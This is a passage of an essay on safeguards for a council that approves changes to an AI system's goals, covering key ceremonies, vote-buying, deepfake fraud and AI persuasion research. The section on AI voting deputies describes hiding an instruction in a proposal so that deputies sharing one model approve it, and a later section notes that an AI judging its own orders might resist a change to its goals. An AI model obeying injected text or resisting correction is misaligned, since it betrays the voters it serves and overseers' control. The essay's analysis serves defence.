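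*Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Eklund-Löwinder, 2020) quotes the plans that ICANN's staff put to the people who run the internet's name servers in March 2020. The ceremony could go ahead as planned if enough volunteers could come. If not, ICANN might ask three of them to send in their keys, or drill the deposit boxes open. Myasoedov (2020) objected that getting at the credentials without the volunteers there would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. ICANN could always have drilled the boxes, so the volunteers' keys protect the root mainly because drilling would be hard to hide and hard to explain.

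ICANN decided against drilling. According to its *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), four volunteers arranged to send their credentials securely to four surrogates near Los Angeles, subject to the board's approval. ICANN moved the ceremony to its site there and kept as few people in the room as possible. The device still needed its three cards. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) is the official record and includes the broadcast and the audit footage.

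The participants also produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again soon. ICANN gave Verisign the signatures in stages. According to Pavez (2020), who managed the keys, it handed over the last set, for early 2021, on 16 November. If one of the keys covered by that set had leaked in the summer, ICANN could still have withheld the signatures for it.

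The surrogates were a weaker check than the volunteers, since people who live near one another and deal with one organiser are easier to deceive or pressure together. But the change kept its authority because the volunteers whose keys ICANN used had agreed, outsiders could object to the plan beforehand, and the board entitled to approve an exception did so. Anyone can still compare what happened with what ICANN announced. By contrast, a fraudster who claims that an emergency has made the usual steps impossible typically wants a quick decision that nobody else hears about.

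The council should copy the method more readily than the exception. Waiting was dangerous for ICANN because the root's signatures expire. The AI system's goals don't expire, so if members can't travel, the engineers can nearly always leave the goals unchanged for another month. The council could therefore write an emergency procedure for pausing the system but not for changing its goals.

### Proving who voted without showing how

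Council members sign openly, so everyone can see who approved an order. Open voting would be dangerous in a public election, because an employer or a violent husband could check how someone had voted. But if nobody can connect a vote to a voter, it is harder to show that only entitled people voted and that each voted once.

Polling stations check who is entitled to vote in one place and collect the votes in another. An official finds the voter's name on the register and crosses it off. The voter then puts a ballot that doesn't identify her in a box with hundreds of others. Observers can compare the number of names crossed off with the number of ballots in the box, but nobody can tell which ballot is hers.

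Helios does something similar with arithmetic. Suppose a voter chooses yes, which counts as *v* = 1, or no, which counts as 0. Her computer picks a random number *r* and publishes the pair

(*g*^*r*, *g*^*v* · *h*^*r*),

where *g* is a fixed public number and *h* is the election's public key. (All calculations keep only remainders, as in RSA.) The name of the voter, or an alias, can stand next to the pair, because nobody can work out *v* from it without the trustees' keys. If officials multiply all the pairs together, the exponents add up, and the product is an encryption of the total number of yes votes. The trustees decrypt only that total. Each voter also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that her *v* is 0 or 1, since otherwise she could enter 500.

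Anyone can therefore check that every vote came from a person on the register and that the total is right. The vote stays secret unless enough trustees cheat or the voter chooses to reveal it. If she saves *r* and gives it to someone who is paying her, he can recompute the pair and see that she voted yes. He can also watch her vote, which is a problem for postal voting too.

Secret voting gives limited protection in a very small group, however good the cryptography is. If five council members voted in secret and the result was five to nil, everyone would know how each had voted. This is one reason open signatures suit the council better. Another is that the council has to be able to ask a member about an order she approved.

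### Lying safely to a bully

Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson set out a stricter standard for remote voting in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005). A system that merely stops a voter from proving how she voted still lets a bully order her to stay at home, vote at random or hand over her voting credential. Under their definition of coercion resistance, a bully must be unable to tell whether she has obeyed any such order or has only pretended to. (They allow for what the result itself gives away. If a candidate gets no votes at all, everyone who promised to vote for him was lying.)

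Their system gives voters a way to lie convincingly.

1. When she registers, a voter privately receives a secret credential, a long random number. The officials publish an encrypted copy of it on the electoral roll.
2. To vote, she sends an encryption of her choice and an encryption of her credential through a channel that hides who sent them.
3. If a bully demands her credential, she makes up another random number and gives him that. He can vote with it, and the system accepts his ballot without comment.
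4. After voting closes, the officials remove repeated votes, shuffle the ballots and the roll, and test whether each ballot's encrypted credential matches one on the roll. The test shows only whether two encrypted numbers are equal. They discard ballots that don't match and decrypt the choices on the rest.

The bully can see that officials discarded some ballots but can't tell whether his was one of them. Buying votes becomes a bad investment, because any seller can hand over a worthless number.

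The protection works only if the bully isn't watching when the voter registers, she has one unwatched moment to cast her real vote, and enough of the officials are honest. The original method is also slow because it finds repeated votes by comparing every ballot with every other, which means about 500 billion comparisons for a million ballots. Later designs are faster, but a voter still has to manage a real and a fake credential while frightened, and the system can't warn her if she mixes them up, because a bully would see the warning too.

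### Keys that a holder can rent out

All this assumes that the voter knows her own credential. In *Complete Knowledge* (2024), Mahimna Kelkar, Juels and colleagues studied the case where she doesn't. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that runs a program that even the machine's owner can't inspect or change. The processor can also prove to others which program is running there.

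A voter can let such a program generate her key and keep it. She can still use the key through the program, but the program will sell her vote to the highest bidder. *Liquefaction* (2024) explains why a buyer would trust this. With an ordinary key, she could take his money and then vote as she liked, but here she can't override his vote because she has never seen the key. Limiting each person to one credential doesn't prevent this, because each seller rents out only her own.

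*DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes working code for a "Dark DAO", a hidden group of voters who have sold their votes in this way. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is an online group that holds shared money and votes on how to spend it. Members usually have votes in proportion to the digital tokens they own. The project published its code because it considered the immediate danger small. In most DAOs, a few members hold so many tokens that buying thousands of small votes achieves little. The threat would therefore grow as voting power became more evenly spread.

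Kelkar and colleagues proposed that voters prove "complete knowledge" of their keys, meaning that they have seen the whole key or could have. A phone's secure chip could certify that it will show the voter her key on request. Because she may then have a copy, no program can guarantee a vote buyer exclusive control of the key, and the buyer must again rely on her word.

The proof restores her ability to cheat the buyer, but it doesn't show that she is choosing freely. Someone standing behind her can force her vote even if she has seen her key. The proof also conflicts with the advice to use a signing device that never reveals its key, since a device that hides the key from everyone is part of what a vote seller needs. The council can accept this because the clerk supplies the devices and watches members use them, so a member has no chance to install a rental program. In an election with ten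 million voters, officials could instead give each voter a printed credential in a private booth. A voter could still sell hers, but she could also keep a copy or give the buyer a false one.

### Votes cast by AI deputies

Few members of online organisations want to read every proposal, and AI agents can now do it for them. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) gives the example of the UOMI Network, where agents vote for token holders according to rules set in advance. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes Ailve DAO, where an AI agent analyses proposals, manages the voting and can pay out money. The design in *QOC DAO* (2025) ends with people taking no part in the decision. Agents imitate groups of stakeholders and score each proposal, and the combined score determines the outcome.

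In *DAO-AI* (2025), an agent's simulated votes matched the real outcome of proposals about 93% of the time. Supporters can cite this as evidence that such agents vote much as people do, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the organisations approved proposals. If 93% of proposals passed, a program that approved everything would do equally well. Matching the outcome also doesn't show that an agent would vote as a particular member would, since she may have been in the minority.

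Deputies help solve the problem of low turnout in these organisations, which often lets a small group decide for everyone. But if many deputies run on the same AI model, one attack can control all their votes. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 members with one vote each, and 400 of them use deputies that run on the same model. An attacker hides an instruction in a proposal to make the model approve it. He gets 400 votes and needs only 101 of the other 600 to win a majority of all members. If the proposal needs only a majority of votes cast, and 60 of those 600 members vote, the deputies cast 87% of the votes and can pass it alone. The votes would look independent in the public record, which would show 400 separate keys, each used with its owner's permission.

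The 400 owners could have this problem even if they had set careful limits. *Slaying the Dragon* warns that attackers can exploit agents whose aims match their owners' perfectly, and that owners who trust their agents too much may miss changes in the outside world.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests capping the share of voting power that AI agents may use, and notes that no DAO currently enforces a cap. In the example, a cap of 20% would cut the deputies' votes to 200. But an organisation can enforce a cap only if it knows which votes came from agents, and a member who gives an agent her own key hides that. A cap also ignores whether the agents share a model, although 200 deputies that share one are a greater risk than 200 that use 20 different ones. A more direct safeguard would be to delay any proposal that passes only because of the deputies' votes, and ask the deputies' owners to review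 it themselves.

### Comments filed in people's names

Government agencies often invite public comments before they make a rule. Officials should judge the comments by their arguments rather than count them as votes, but they do notice numbers, which gives people a reason to invent supporters.

Nearly 18 million of the comments on the American internet rules in 2017 were fake, some under real people's names and others under invented ones. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that a campaign funded by broadband companies had produced more than 8.5 million of them, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A 19-year-old college student who took the opposite side had filed more than 7.7 million under invented names. A personhood credential would have stopped the student. To find out whether a real person's name was misused, an investigator usually has to ask that person. In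 2017 the Wall Street Journal surveyed 2,757 people whose email addresses appeared on comments with repeated wording, and 72% said they had nothing to do with the comments.

Eight years later the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, considered rules to move homes away from gas heating. It received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, and its board rejected them by seven votes to five in June 2025. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, a firm whose software helps organise comment campaigns, to deliver many of the emailed comments.

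The agency found the language and technical data of the emails suspicious and contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine. Five replied, and three of them said they hadn't sent a comment.

If everyone who replied told the truth, at least three of the 175 comments were false and at least two were genuine. The false share of the sample could be anywhere from 2% to 99%, because 170 people didn't answer. The five replies therefore don't show that 60% of all the comments, or 12,000, were fake. People whose names had been misused may have been the most likely to reply, or they may have deleted a puzzling email from an agency they had never heard of. The agency told Government Technology that it had received too few responses to draw a definitive conclusion. It also didn't establish that AI had written the comments.

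Like a council order, a comment is authentic if the people named on it approved the text, even if AI wrote it. If a named person honestly denies sending a comment, somebody may have forged it. She may instead have agreed only to "support affordable energy" and never seen the letter that software wrote for her, or she may have forgotten pressing "send".

The agency would learn more by asking sooner. It could email every commenter a copy of the comment within the hour, with a link to confirm or disown it, and count only confirmed comments when it reports how many people objected. An attacker could confirm forged comments from email accounts he had created, so the agency should also send letters to a random sample of the named commenters, using addresses from an independent source. If it wrote to 400 people and 200 replied, 120 of them with denials, it would know that between 30% and 80% of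 the sampled comments were not from the people named on them. That range is still wide, but the agency would have it before the board voted.

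## Genuine approval from people who were deceived, pressured or not attending

A commenter who clicks "confirm" has approved her letter, even if someone lied to her about how the new rules would affect her heating bill. Fraudsters used this kind of approval to take €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that in February Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, got a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. An impostor then called, using an AI copy of the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm, and confirmed the request. Molesini believed him and told his own finance department to arrange the transfers.

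According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognised the voice. The sum was normal for such a deal, and the message mentioned technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly.

The chairman himself gave the order that reached the finance department, knowing that it would send the money to those accounts, and his staff accepted that he was entitled to give it. The identity, control and content links therefore held, and apparently the authority link did too. The will link failed because he was mistaken about the reason for the transfer.

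The fraudsters had also prepared the head of finance for the chairman's request. Citing a Milan court's seizure decree, *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) reports that he got a WhatsApp message of his own from someone posing as the company's chief executive, saying that the chairman would soon ask for urgent, confidential transfers. When the chairman did ask, the two men's stories seemed to confirm each other.

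### What the law lets a signer undo

In English contract law, some kinds of lies and pressure make a contract void, but most make it only voidable, so it stands unless the signer undoes it.

| What went wrong | Usual effect | What the signer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deceived her about what she was signing | Void | The document was radically different from what she believed, and she wasn't careless |
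| The other party deceived her about the reasons for signing | Voidable | The false statement helped to persuade her |
| The other party threatened her (duress) | Voidable | The threat was illegitimate and contributed to her decision |
| The other party abused her trust or dependence (undue influence) | Voidable | The abuse, which courts presume in some relationships |
| She lacked the mental capacity to decide | Voidable | The other party knew this or should have known |

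Other legal systems draw some of these lines elsewhere, and even in England a will made without mental capacity is void.

Bybit's staff were deceived about what they were signing, because their screens showed one transfer while their devices signed another. Fideuram's chairman knew he was ordering transfers but was deceived about the reasons for them.

Courts rarely accept that a signed document is void. In a 1970 House of Lords case, a 78-year-old widow, Mrs Gallie, had broken her glasses and signed a deed without reading it. She thought she was giving her house to her nephew, but the deed transferred it to his business associate, who mortgaged it and stopped paying. The Lords held her to her signature because she had meant to part with the house, so the deed wasn't different enough from what she intended, and because a building society had lent money relying on it.

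A court can set aside an agreement made under threat even if the signer also had good reasons to sign. Alexander Barton, an Australian company director, bought out a former chairman who had threatened to have him killed. The deal made commercial sense, but in 1973 the Privy Council set it aside because the threats had contributed to his decision. Undue influence can occur without a threat or a lie, for example when a carer has become the only person whose advice an old man hears. A council member who has relied on one AI assistant for every briefing for three years could be in a similar position, although courts developed the rule for relationships between people.

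The difference between void and voidable matters most to outsiders. In *Cundy v Lindsay* (1878), a fraudster ordered handkerchiefs by post under a name that looked like a respectable firm's, then sold them to an innocent buyer. The House of Lords held the original sale void because the seller had meant to deal only with the real firm, so the buyer had to pay the seller for them. In *Phillips v Brooks* (1919), a man in a jeweller's shop pretended to be Sir George Bullough, bought a ring with a worthless cheque, and pawned the ring. The court held that sale voidable. The jeweller hadn't undone it before the pawnbroker lent money on the ring, so the pawnbroker won.

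The right to undo a payment is also worth little once the money has moved on. Reuters reports that Fideuram recovered about €53 million, but that some €36 million passed through a network of accounts into cryptocurrency. (Williams puts the missing sum at €39.5 million.)

Suppose a forged briefing persuades three council members to sign new goals for an AI system, and a hospital relies on the system for a month before anyone discovers the forgery. If the order was void, the engineers had no authority for anything they did that month, although they followed the procedure exactly. If it was voidable, the council can restore the old goals, and what the engineers did in good faith remains valid. The council should treat an order based on a false briefing as voidable. It should treat an order as void if somebody swapped the text, because the clause requires members to approve the exact text.

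### How far a conversation with an AI can move people

An AI system can mislead a signer with arguments as well as forged messages, and researchers have measured how well the arguments work.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults chatted by text with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved the average rating by 11.8 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence helped much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

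Newer models are better at persuading people than expert humans are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by about 13. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

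People can change their opinions without acting on them, though, and signing is an act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a study of 14,779 British adults. After a chat of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. In two experiments, persuasive chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with neutral ones. The approaches that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that got the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. An attacker may therefore do better to target a member who half agrees with an order than one who opposes it.

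These participants were paid to have the conversation, and signing a petition takes little effort. A council member who takes her job seriously and hears both sides would probably be swayed less. But a quorum can magnify even a moderate effect. Suppose each of the five members has a 20% chance of signing a bad order, independently of the others. The chance that at least three sign is about 6%. If conversations with an AI raise each member's chance by 13 points, to 33%, the chance of a valid order rises to about 20%.

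People often don't notice that an AI is steering them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and fewer than one in four of those users noticed any steering. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the share who chose one only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. Labelling a council briefing "AI-generated summary" may therefore do little to protect the members who read it.

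### Approving without looking

Some people approve requests by reflex, a habit engineers call approval fatigue, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade them. Programs such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before each command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been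 more careless than people with something to lose.

Adding approvers helps less than one might hope. If three people as inattentive as the average tester independently review a dangerous order, all three approve it 64% of the time (0.864³). That rises to 86% if they are as tired as the testers were late in a session.

People check some requests more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although they may reject many of them because they want something different, not because they have spotted a danger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets with the general public on an identification task. People switched from their own answer to an AI's wrong one at rates of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. They did far better than the testers, perhaps because they had to give their own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites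 earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they were asked to decide before seeing it.

The effort required to object can also affect whether people approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its mistakes when correcting them took extra work. If a council member can approve an order with one button but has to write a page to object, the form encourages approval. The clerk could instead ask all members to write two sentences about the order, whether they approve or object, before they see anyone's summary of it.

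### Safeguards, and what they cost in an emergency

The council already makes every order wait two days, but that is too short for persuasion to wear off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. No council can wait that long, so the two days are useful mainly for checking facts.

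Fraudsters try to take that time away. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, calls this "decision compression". An attacker creates urgency, demands secrecy and keeps the victim busy on channels he controls. Ashraf hasn't tested his model on a set of cases, but it describes the Fideuram fraud well. According to Williams, the first €5 million left on the day of the first message and the last payments two days later, when a Portuguese bank that had received some of the money raised the alarm. A two-day delay would have kept the money at Fideuram, but the Portuguese bank would then have had no suspicious transfers to report, so somebody at Fideuram would have had to use the delay to uncover the fraud by ringing Intesa's chief executive on a known number.

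Independent advice can help people resist pressure from someone close to them. In 2001 the House of Lords considered several cases in which wives had let a bank use the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. It said banks should have a solicitor explain the risks to the wife in person, without her husband in the room. But it allowed the husband's own solicitor to do this, partly to keep costs down, which makes the advice less independent. The council's adviser should have had no part in preparing the order and shouldn't be chosen by the person proposing it. The adviser should also see the original evidence, since someone who reads only the forged briefing will probably repeat it. In an emergency, it could take hours to find an adviser and hours more for them to understand the problem, so the council could appoint two in advance and pay them to stay familiar with the system.

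Asking a member to restate the order in her own words takes only a few minutes and can expose a swapped text or a member who hasn't read the order, provided that nobody is feeding her the answer. This check wouldn't have stopped Fideuram's chairman, who could have explained the supposed deal well. It would have been more useful to ask how he knew that the request came from Intesa's chief executive. According to Williams, the chairman didn't recognise the number the message came from. The clerk could ask each member which facts persuaded her, who told her each one, and whether she checked any of them with anyone else. A frightened or inarticulate member may answer badly even when her decision is sound, so a poor answer should lead to another conversation rather than a refusal.

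A second approver has to start from a source that the person making the request didn't supply. An approver who didn't hear the first conversation can't be swayed by that caller's voice or tone, but can still be deceived separately. Fideuram's head of finance hadn't heard the chairman's call, but this didn't help because the fraudsters had a separate conversation with him. Starting from an independent source is slow because nobody can brief the approver to save time, and it may take most of a day if the approver is asleep on another continent.

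The drawbacks of all four safeguards are greatest when the current goals are doing harm and pausing the system would do harm too. Suppose an error in the goals makes the system recommend dangerous doses at a hospital that can't work without it. Patients could die during a two-day wait. The council could allow three members to restore, within the hour, an earlier version of the goals that had already passed the full procedure. The order would lapse after four days unless the council confirmed it in the usual way. An attacker who deceived three members could then bring back old goals for a short time, which might do harm, but he couldn't introduce new ones.

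### Who may say that a signer did not mean it

Suppose the safeguards fail and three members sign an order. The clerk believes a misleading briefing persuaded them, and he has to decide whether to carry out the order.

One view is that only an informed and free decision deserves obedience. A council requires its members' signatures because it wants their judgment, and if a fraudster has given them false information, the order reflects his judgment instead. A surgeon who lies to a patient about the purpose of an operation can't defend himself by pointing to her signed consent form. A clerk who knows the council was given false information and carries out the order anyway is helping the fraudster.

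The opposing view is that anyone who is allowed to overrule a genuine signature because the signer "did not really mean it" takes over her authority. Every decision rests on incomplete information, and somebody has usually tried to influence it. If the clerk is allowed to look for such defects, he will find one in any order he dislikes and overlook the same defect in orders he likes. The clerk would then decide which of the council's signatures count. The danger is greater if the AI system itself is allowed to judge, since it may have reasons to resist an order to change its goals. It could sincerely conclude that the members had misunderstood, and outsiders could not easily distinguish that from disobedience.

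The Mental Capacity Act 2005, the part of English law that lets people override someone's choices most completely, guards against this danger. It requires everyone to presume that an adult can make her own decisions, and an unwise decision isn't enough to show that she can't. Likewise, a clerk who thinks an order is foolish has no evidence yet that anyone deceived the signers.

Supporters of the first view can reply that some defects can be established without reading a signer's mind. Whether Intesa's chief executive sent the message is a question of fact, and a threatening letter can be produced as evidence. But that leaves open which falsehoods matter. A 40-page briefing will contain mistakes, and someone has to decide whether a wrong figure on page 31 would have changed the result.

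The signer is usually the best person to ask whether her approval should stand. The advantage of treating such acts as voidable is that the deceived person can undo the contract or keep it, and a stranger can't undo it for her. Her answer may surprise people who want to protect her. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the chatbot had been promoting, then let them choose again between their book and a dollar. About a third had originally kept the book. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, that share fell by only about five points, so most people stood by a choice the chatbot had steered. A book is a small matter, and people may defend a choice to avoid looking foolish. Still, an outsider who cancelled all the steered choices would have overruled more people than he helped.

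The clerk has to show the signer the evidence that somebody deceived her, because asking "are you sure?" isn't enough. Fideuram's chairman still believed the story and would have said yes. A threatened member is harder to help, since she will confirm the order for as long as the threat lasts. The council could add a paragraph to its clause.

> Anyone may give the clerk evidence that somebody deceived or threatened a signer. The clerk shows the evidence to each signer in private and may delay the order once, by up to two days. The order then stands unless a signer withdraws. If the independent panel finds that somebody threatened a signer, her signature does not count, and another member may sign in her place. If a signer learns after the order takes effect that somebody deceived her, she may ask the panel to suspend the order while the council votes again. Anything others did in good faith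 before the suspension remains valid.

This lets the clerk interrupt the council, but he can't approve or cancel an order, or renew the delay whenever he likes. An AI system that suspects deception can report it the same way anyone else can. The panel has more power because it can discount a signature against the signer's stated wishes, but only another council member can provide a replacement signature.

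Someone who wants to block a genuine order could still invent a threat. If two members oppose the order and the panel wrongly discounts the signature of one of the three who support it, nobody is left to sign in her place. The panel should speak to her alone, somewhere she feels safe, before it decides. If she insists that nobody has threatened her, the panel has to judge whether she is telling the truth or is too frightened to, and a mistake either way would take the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

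## When there is no single answer to who the same person is

A panel that speaks to a signer alone assumes that there is only one of that signer. The council's other checks also depend on each member having one body, one mind that continues from year to year, and one voice that can hold only one conversation at a time.

| Check | What it assumes | How it could give two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Face, or presence in the room | Each person has one body | Two bodies have the same memories |
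| Call-back to a known voice | She can hold only one conversation at once | She lets software with her voice take some of her calls |
| Question about a shared memory | Only she remembers it as her own experience | A copy of her does too |
| Three of five signatures | Nobody can turn one member into two | One member divides |
| Two days to withdraw | Whoever withdraws is the person who signed | One copy signs and the other withdraws |

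Some of these cases are hypothetical because nobody can copy a human mind yet. But software that imitates particular people already exists, dementia is common, and a rule that governs a powerful AI system may have to last for decades.

### One member becomes two

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke argued in the 1690s that a person continues for as long as the same consciousness does, whatever happens to the body. An earlier act belongs to a person if she is conscious of it as her own. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, he called "person" a "Forensick Term appropriating Actions and their Merit", meaning that people use the word to decide who should answer for what.

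On Locke's view, a man who can't remember what he did while drunk is not the same person who did it. But Locke thought a court could still justly punish him, because it can prove what he did and he can't prove that he has forgotten it. The council treats a member who denies her signature in much the same way. Locke's test doesn't help, though, if two people both remember signing.

Parfit considered such a case in his 1971 article *Personal Identity*. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. There are three possible descriptions of what happened to him.

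- He has died. But he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully, and it is hard to see how a second success could kill him.
- He is one of the two. But the two are exactly alike, so nothing could make him one and not the other.
- He is both. But they could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other. If they fought a duel, there would seem to be three people fighting, one on each side and one on both.

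Parfit concluded that if a man divides into two people, the question of which one he is may have no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. He advised people to answer the questions that matter, such as who is responsible for an act, without first deciding who is identical to whom. Parfit (1993) later argued in two steps that identity can't be what matters in survival. First, one person can't be identical with two different people. Second, when a man divides, his relation to each resulting person contains everything that matters in survival. Someone who cares about being the only one can reject the second step.

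The council can take Parfit's advice without accepting his whole argument. If a member divides, both resulting people can explain an order she signed last year, so the panel can question both. But the council has good reason not to give each of them a vote, because a member could then get a quorum by dividing twice.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss the same problem for elections in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). If people could duplicate themselves, they expect that countries would change their constitutions to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning. Someone who made copies might have to share one vote with them. The danger is greater with software minds, because if the number of copies of one mind doubled every day, they would outnumber 20 million voters in 25 days. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman conclude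 that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society has to regulate their creation or change the principle of one person, one vote. They also suggest that closely related copies of an AI might share responsibilities, much as a person today answers for what she did years ago.

Copies of a member can easily share one vote until they disagree. Suppose two ordinary members sign an order, one copy of a third member signs too, and the other copy refuses. If each copy has half a vote, the order has two and a half signatures. The council could instead count the third member's vote only when both copies agree, but then an enemy could silence her by secretly making a copy that always objects. A better rule would leave the vote with the body that the records office enrolled, and ignore any copy that the council hadn't approved beforehand. This rule is arbitrary, and the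 excluded copy will remember being appointed to the council. But it is clear, and the council can adopt it before anybody knows which copy would gain.

### Doubles made from interviews

The closest thing to a copy of a living person today is a language model given information about her and told to answer as she would. Park, Zou and colleagues built such doubles of 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, and each also answered surveys and played games for real money. The researchers then asked each double questions whose answers they had withheld from it.

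The study became known for the finding, recounted in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), that doubles based on the interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The researchers have since revised their paper with results from a much newer model, which help to interpret the 85% figure.

| How the answers were predicted | Share that matched the person's own |
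|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| A double that knew only age, sex and similar facts | 60.4% |
| A double that had the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these doubles was 92% as accurate as the person's own second attempt. By the same measure, always choosing the most common answer was 75% as accurate, so the double closed about two-thirds of the gap between that simple method and the person's own score. In the money games, the interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions.

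*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested doubles on questions unlike those in the data they were built from, and the results were less favourable. Doubles with a rich record of the person scored 0.748 for accuracy, those with only demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of double. The average correlation between the doubles' answers and the people's was 0.197, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Doubles therefore seem to do best on familiar questions of opinion. An unusual order about an AI system's goals is more like the new questions, on which they did badly.

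But even an imperfect double can pass an identity check, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. Suppose a clerk checks a member's identity by asking 20 questions about her opinions, and requires at least 15 answers to match those she gave a fortnight ago. If each answer matches at the rates in the revised study, independently of the others, the real member passes about 79% of the time and her double about 53%. The clerk can't raise the pass mark much without often rejecting the real member.

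A double of a member, however accurate, has no more right to vote for her than her AI agent does. If she fell into a coma, two companies could build doubles of her that disagreed about an order, and the council would have no reason to call either of them the member. Both would also imitate the person she was on the day of the interview, and she might have changed her mind since then.

### Whether earlier wishes bind a changed person

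Doctors already have to choose between what a patient once wanted and what she seems to want now. Suppose a woman signs a statement saying that nobody should prolong her life if she develops dementia. Years later she has dementia, has forgotten the statement, and enjoys music and gardening.

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that others should respect her earlier decision. He thought people have a right to make their own decisions so that they can shape their whole lives by their own values, which someone with serious dementia can no longer do. He gave the example of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. If he begs for blood after an accident while in his right mind, doctors should give it to him, because he has made a new decision. But if the accident has left him deranged,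 his plea doesn't cancel the document.

Dworkin acknowledged that his argument assumes a person with dementia is still the person who signed the directive. The law professor Rebecca Dresser challenged that assumption in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, she pointed to the theory that identity depends on psychological continuity, which implies that severe dementia may produce a new person. She also argued that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so doctors can't do anything for interests the patient no longer has. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she held that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she added evidence that people overestimate how much illness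 and disability will reduce their well-being, so the earlier decision may rest on a mistake.

Dworkin later replied that people care about more than their own experiences. A sailor who loves his wooden boat wants it to last, and his friends can preserve it for his sake after he dies. In the same way, doctors can respect a woman's wish to avoid what she saw as an undignified end, even though she no longer understands that wish.

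Deciding whether she is the same person wouldn't settle the dispute. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts for the sake of argument that she is, but would still follow her present interests as long as she can value anything, such as her family. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock allow that she may not be the same person, but would give the earlier person something like a property right over what happens to a successor who is no longer a person at all. *Remaining True to Ourselves* defends a middle position, in which neither her past values nor her present outlook has sole authority.

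Courts and governments have had to act while philosophers still disagree. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld a finding that a doctor had acted with due care in ending the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, based on her written request. It said doctors should interpret such a request by what the patient intended as well as by its wording. They may not carry it out if the patient's present behaviour shows that her condition isn't the one she had in mind, and there is reason to consult two independent doctors first. Quebec has allowed advance requests since October 2024. *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Canada's justice minister announced federal legislation on them this October, though each province will decide whether to allow them.

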